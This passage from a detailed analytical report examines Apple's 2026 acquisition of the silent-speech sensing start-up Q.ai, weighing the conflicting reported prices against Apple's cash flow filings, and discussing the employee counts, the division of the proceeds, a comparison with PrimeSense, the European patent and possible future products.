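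Srouji's word "imaging" is the only hint of an optical sensor. Software that only cleaned up recorded sound would not need images, but the device in Q.ai's patents takes pictures of laser light on the cheek. Neither man mentioned faces or silent speech. Reporters got those details and the claims about emotions and heart rate from the patents. Q.ai had tried to patent such uses, but Apple had not said it wanted them.

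### The reported prices

Calcalist estimated the price at $1.5 billion without naming a source. Nellis put it at about $1.6 billion, citing one person familiar with the matter. The Financial Times reported the highest figure in *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026), attributing it to people familiar with the terms.

Most outlets that reported $2 billion, including Globes and Bloomberg, were repeating the Financial Times, so their reports add no evidence for the figure. The Financial Times appears to have the best sourcing, with more than one person who knew the terms, but Reuters had seen its figure and still reported a lower one. What looks like an earlier version of the Reuters article, also titled *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, quotes the Financial Times and describes its figure as one that "Reuters could independently verify". This is probably a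 slip for "could not", because the version with Nellis's byline gives $1.6 billion instead.

The sources may also have counted different things. A company that buys a start-up for its engineers often promises them extra pay if they stay for several years, and only some of the sources may have included that money in the price. None of the three reports explains what its figure covers.

### What Apple's accounts show

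Apple's cash flow statement has no separate line for acquisitions, so the cash Apple paid for Q.ai should fall under "Other" in the investing section. The figures are running totals from the start of Apple's financial year in late September, so subtracting the previous quarter's total gives the amount for a single quarter.

Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* show that the company had spent $154 million under "Other" by 27 December 2025. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the following quarter gives a total of $1,584 million by 28 March 2026. Apple therefore spent $1,430 million under this heading in the quarter in which it announced the purchase. Its *Condensed Consolidated Statements of Cash Flows* (2026) show that the total had risen by only $196 million more, to $1,780 million, by 27 June.

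| Quarter ending | "Other" investing payments |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $603 million |
| March 2025 | $32 million |
| June 2025 | $340 million |
| December 2025 | $154 million |
| March 2026 | $1,430 million |
| June 2026 | $196 million |

The table omits the quarter to September 2025, which Apple covers in its annual accounts. The jump in early 2026 would be hard to explain without Q.ai. The figure for the next quarter is small, so Apple probably did not pay a large part of the price in cash that spring.

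Apple may not have paid all of the $1,430 million to Q.ai's owners. The other five quarters in the table average $265 million. If Apple's other payments in early 2026 totaled about that much, roughly $1.2 billion was for Q.ai. Using the lowest or highest of the five quarters instead of the average gives $1.4 billion or $0.8 billion. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'* (2026) reports that Apple also bought Sonera, a Californian sensor company, in 2026, so some of the remainder may have been for that purchase.

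Even if Q.ai accounted for the whole $1,430 million, the cash would fall short of every reported price.

| Reported price | Shortfall if all $1,430 million was for Q.ai | Shortfall if $1,165 million was |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $70 million | $335 million |
| $1.6 billion | $170 million | $435 million |
| $2 billion | $570 million | $835 million |

Several things could explain the gap. Apple may have deferred part of the price, or promised employees shares that they receive only if they stay. Companies also normally subtract any cash the purchased business already had, though Q.ai can't have had much compared with these sums. "Other" is also a net figure, so any money Apple received from selling an investment would offset some of what it spent.

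Apple probably didn't pay the sellers much in newly issued shares. It issued $878 million of stock in the six months to March 2026, only slightly more than the $825 million it issued in the same period a year earlier. Promises of future shares are harder to rule out. Apple granted its staff 66 million share awards in those six months, worth an average of $256 each. A $500 million package for Q.ai's employees would have been about 2 million awards, or 3 per cent of the total, too few to identify in the accounts.

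The filings therefore fit $1.5 billion or $1.6 billion more easily than $2 billion. If the Financial Times is right, more than a quarter of the price, and probably a larger share, was not paid in cash by March. That could be the case if the higher figure included pay for staying at Apple.

Apple's intangible assets, such as patents and licences, rose by $12.8 billion before depreciation in the same six months. That is several times the highest estimate for Q.ai, so most of the increase must have come from something else, and the figure doesn't help settle the matter.

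### Apple's second-largest purchase

The claim that Q.ai was Apple's second-largest acquisition began with investors who had sold the company. GV made it in its post about the sale, and Eden Shochat of Aleph wrote that Apple had made only one larger purchase in 50 years. Globes attributed the claim to the Financial Times's sources, but the Financial Times had quoted GV.

Even so, the claim is probably true. CTech's *What made Q.ai worth $1.5 billion to Apple* lists Apple's earlier large purchases: $3 billion for the headphone company Beats in 2014, $1 billion for Intel's modem business in 2019 and about $500 million for Anobit, an Israeli maker of memory technology, in 2011. All three reported prices for Q.ai fall between those of Beats and Intel's modem business. Adjusting for inflation doesn't change the order, since $1 billion in 2019 was worth roughly $1.3 billion by 2026.

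Engadget's *Apple acquires Q.ai for a reported $2 billion* sensibly makes the deal's rank among Apple's acquisitions depend on the reported price being right. Another article by CTech gave a price range starting at $1 billion, which would only have tied the deal with Apple's purchase of Intel's modem business. However, Apple's cash payments make a price that low unlikely.

The purchase was large by Apple's standards but small relative to its profits. Apple earned $42.1 billion in the last three months of 2025, or about $460 million a day. At that rate, it would earn $1.6 billion in three and a half days and $2 billion in a little over four.

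### 100 employees or 270

Nellis, citing the two companies, wrote that Q.ai's "100 employees", including the three founders, would join Apple. Globes reported the next day that the founders and 270 employees would share in the proceeds.

Globes cites the financial database PitchBook in the same passage, so its figure of 270 may have come from there. The similar figure of 263, from early 2025, is also from a database. Such databases often estimate staff numbers from online profiles, which can include contractors and former employees. The two high figures may therefore be wrong for the same reason, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as they appear to.

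The better-sourced figure for the number of people who moved to Apple is about 100. Q.ai may have paid many more. Its patents mention thousands of hours of recorded speech, and the people who mouthed sentences in front of a laser may not have been permanent employees. If Q.ai had 270 permanent employees and Apple took only 100, about 170 people would have lost their jobs in one of the year's best-known Israeli sales, and the press would probably have reported it.

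Apple's $1.6 billion price works out to $16 million per employee if Q.ai had 100 employees, or about $6 million if it had 270. Investors received much of that money, and the purchase also included the company's patents.

### How the money was divided

According to PitchBook, investors bought 45.8 per cent of Q.ai in 2023. If they still held that share when the company was sold, the division was as follows.

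| Recipients | At $1.6 billion | At $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $733 million | $916 million |
| Founders and employees | $867 million | $1,084 million |

Globes wrote that the founders and employees would divide "some $1 billion". This matches the figure in the $2 billion column, so the newspaper probably calculated it from PitchBook's percentage and the Financial Times's price. The Globes figure is therefore not separate evidence for either.

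Globes also expected each founder to receive hundreds of millions of dollars. At the lower price, $200 million for each of the three founders would take $600 million of the $867 million and leave $267 million for everyone else. That would average about $2.8 million each for 97 other employees, or $1 million each for 267.

Globes estimated that Aleph, Kleiner Perkins and GV would each get $100 million to $150 million, and the smaller investors tens of millions. GV belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet profited when Apple, one of its main rivals, bought Q.ai.

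The real division may have been quite different, because the 45.8 per cent dates from 2023. A company that raises money later usually issues new shares, which reduces the percentage held by existing owners. If Q.ai had sold new investors 20 per cent of the enlarged company in 2024, the founders' and employees' share would have fallen from 54.2 per cent to 43.4. They would then have received $694 million from a $1.6 billion sale instead of $867 million, and the price would have had to be $2 billion for them to receive the same amount. Any separate stake that investors bought in 2022 would also have reduced the founders' part. Money that Apple promised to employees who stayed would have increased what employees received, since investors don't share in it.

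CTech's estimate of the investors' profit suggests that they did own more. It reported that they invested about $100 million and made roughly ten times their money, which means they received about $1 billion. If founders and employees also received $1 billion, the two groups split a total of $2 billion evenly. If the price was $1.6 billion, CTech and Globes can't both be right.

### Comparison with the sale of PrimeSense

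Apple paid four to six times as much for Q.ai as it had for PrimeSense, or about three to four times as much after adjusting for inflation. PrimeSense's $350 million price was equivalent to about $490 million in 2026 dollars.

| | PrimeSense | Q.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Time from founding to sale | About 8 years | About 3½ years |
| Reported price | About $350 million | $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion |
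| Money raised | About $85 million | $24.5 million to about $100 million |
| Devices sold | More than 24 million | None |

PrimeSense was a much more proven business than Q.ai, but by the time of its sale it had lost Microsoft as its main customer. Buyers could see what its technology had earned and that those earnings were about to fall. Q.ai had no sales, so its price depended on what Apple thought it could do with the invention.

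The founders' payouts differed even more than the sale prices. PrimeSense's five founders probably shared $50 million to $85 million, and a single Q.ai founder may have received more. Silver Lake and other investors had invested a lot in PrimeSense relative to its sale price. Q.ai sold for at least 15 times the highest estimate of the money it had raised, which left far more for everyone.

Apple's experience with PrimeSense may also have raised the price of Q.ai. CTech called the 2013 purchase unusually large for its time and, in retrospect, a bargain. Apple had already seen one of Maizels's sensors take years to reach a phone and then become part of a feature millions of people use daily. This would have made it easier for Apple to accept that Q.ai had nothing to sell yet, although nobody involved has said it influenced the decision.

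### Why the founders sold

Shochat and GV both explained the sale by pointing to the number of people Apple could reach. "Some visions are too big for one company to carry alone," Shochat wrote, in a passage quoted by Globes. The newspaper itself attributed the sale to the failed attempt to raise $200 million.

The argument about reach makes sense for this technology in particular. To sell its own headphones, Q.ai would have had to persuade people to replace ones they already liked, matching their sound and battery life as well as reading silent speech. It would also have needed Apple and Google to let its device control their phones. Apple makes the phone, the headphones and the voice assistant, and can change all three together.

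These same difficulties could have put investors off. An investor in a $200 million round would have had to believe that a small company with no sales could build a consumer brand, while Apple only had to believe that the sensor would improve products it was already selling by the million. Q.ai could therefore be worth much more to Apple than to investors.

Even if Globes is right about the failed round, the sale was not a rescue, since Q.ai sold for about 30 times its reported 2023 valuation. A buyer that knows a company is running out of money can usually wait for the price to fall. The investment house that Globes mentions may have helped by making Apple think others were interested, but Globes does not name the firm or any other bidder.

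There is little about the money in either account. Venture capital funds have to sell their holdings eventually, and few of their companies return nearly this much after three and a half years. The offer made each of the founders very rich, which largely explains why they accepted it. If they had kept going, they could have ended up with nothing, as Maizels had once thought likely.

Shochat recalled joining the decisive board call at 2:24 a.m. from his bathroom, with the lights off to avoid waking anyone. He also wrote that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had personally approved the purchase.

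### What Apple bought

Q.ai was closer to making a device than its patents show. SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires AI startup Q.ai for reported $2B* (2026) found job advertisements on the company's website. One was for work on an electro-optical module (a part that combines electronics with light) in a "mass-production-ready device". Another described a device that ran its own version of Linux. CTech's statement that Q.ai never recruited publicly is therefore wrong, at least by the time of the sale.

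The advertisements also mentioned AI models adapted to run on small devices. This matters because the patents didn't specify how much of the processing would happen on a distant server. But job advertisements only describe what a company wants to do, so they don't prove that Q.ai had fitted the whole system into an earbud or that it worked well there.

Globes said the patents described a system that used headphones together with a phone's camera to read the user's lips, and that also detected vibrations in the throat. The main patents rely instead on a laser close to the cheek.

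The Financial Times described the purchase as an attempt to catch up with Meta, Google and OpenAI, which were developing wearable devices for talking to AI. Meta already sold smart glasses that people could control by voice or with a wristband, and SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was working on a voice-controlled device. People may not want to speak to such devices on a train or in an office. A sensor for silent speech would let them give an Apple device commands without talking aloud, which its rivals' microphones can't do.

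CTech also wrote that Apple had tested the technology thoroughly, found no alternative and drawn up a plan for using it, but named no source for these claims. A company spending more than $1 billion would normally do all three, so the writer may have inferred them from the price.

### The team at Apple and its new chief executive

CTech expected Q.ai's staff to join the hardware division under Srouji. Srouji's phrase "with Aviad at the helm" suggests that Maizels would keep leading the group, but the January announcement gave no job titles for him, Wexler or Barliya, and their later roles are also unclear.

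Cook had approved the purchase. John Ternus, previously the head of hardware engineering, replaced him as chief executive at the start of September and sent employees a first memo about his goals a day later, according to פיאלקוב (2026), in *תחילת עידן טרנוס בקופרטינו* ("The Ternus era begins in Cupertino"). Ternus could cancel Cook's projects, but his background is in making devices, and Q.ai's technology needs new hardware more than a new app.

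In August, Tal Inbar replaced Rony Friedman as head of Apple's Israeli branch, and Friedman moved to a division that uses AI to design chips (הלפרין, 2026, *טל ענבר*). Inbar is an engineer who joined Apple through its earlier acquisition of Anobit, another Israeli company. It is not publicly known whether Maizels's group reports to him.

Apple's purchase of Sonera, which a notice on the European Commission's website revealed in September, may matter more to the group's work. Sonera's sensors measure magnetic fields from the brain and body without touching the skin, according to MacRumors. Active nerves and muscles carry small electric currents, which produce magnetic fields. Such a sensor could in principle detect the same muscle activity as EMG without electrodes, although the fields are millions of times weaker than the Earth's. It might complement Q.ai's laser, which detects only the movement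 that follows, but it might also compete with the laser for the limited space in headphones or glasses. Apple has not said whether it plans to combine the two or choose between them.

### The European patent

On 13 May 2026, the European Patent Office published the granted patent on Q.ai's sensing device. The patent shows what Apple can stop competitors from doing, but it contains nothing about the team's work at Apple, because Q.ai had filed the application four years earlier.

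The patent by Maizels and colleagues has 14 claims, the numbered statements that define what it protects. The first covers a device with a bracket that fits the ear, such as a clip or a glasses frame. The last covers a method and doesn't mention an ear or a bracket. It could apply to anyone who turns silently formed words into speech output by shining laser light on the skin and sensing the secondary speckle, whether the laser is in a headphone, a phone or a car's dashboard.

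Both depend on coherent light and secondary speckle. A rival could still read silent speech with ultrasound, as EchoSpeech does, or with electrodes or an ordinary camera. One of the narrower claims adds electrodes to the laser device, which would let Apple protect the combination but not electrodes alone.

Competitors can file an opposition to the patent at the European Patent Office until February 2027, nine months after the grant. If it survives and Apple keeps paying the fees, it can last until May 2042, 20 years after the application.

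### Announced products and forecasts

By early December 2026, Apple had not said that any of its products used Q.ai's technology. It released new headphones, the AirPods Max 2, in the quarter it bought the company, but a few weeks would have been far too little time to add a new optical sensor to an almost finished product.

Apple (2026) noted in its results for the June quarter that it had also introduced the "all-new Siri AI" at its developers' conference. Globes had written in January that Apple had abandoned Siri in favour of Google's Gemini, which was at best an exaggeration. A better Siri would make silent speech more useful, because people would have more reason to talk to it. But the assistant takes ordinary speech and typing, and its launch is not evidence that Apple has made Q.ai's sensor work.

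More specific uses are only forecasts. Bloomberg suggested that the technology could help with audio products and Siri. CTech thought the Vision Pro headset was an obvious place for it, followed by AirPods that could take commands in very noisy places. Both products fit the patents well because they sit close to the face. CTech also proposed it for recognising finer hand gestures on the Apple Watch. That would need a version that reads the wrist, where the muscles and movements are different, and a network trained on them from scratch.

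Globes reported a "prevailing assumption in the industry" that Apple would put the system into its headphones, headset, watch and phone, and use it to infer people's desires and feelings. This is the weakest of the predictions, because Globes named no one who held it and it assumes that a sensor can read feelings from a face.

PrimeSense is a rough guide to how long Apple may need. The iPhone X appeared three years and ten months after Apple bought that company, and the same interval would bring Q.ai's sensor to market in November 2029. The team could be quicker, because Q.ai was already designing a module for mass production, or slower, because PrimeSense had sold millions of working sensors before Apple bought it. CTech doubts that Apple will ever publicly acknowledge using Q.ai's work. If it doesn't, the first sign may be a teardown of new AirPods that finds a laser pointing at the cheek.
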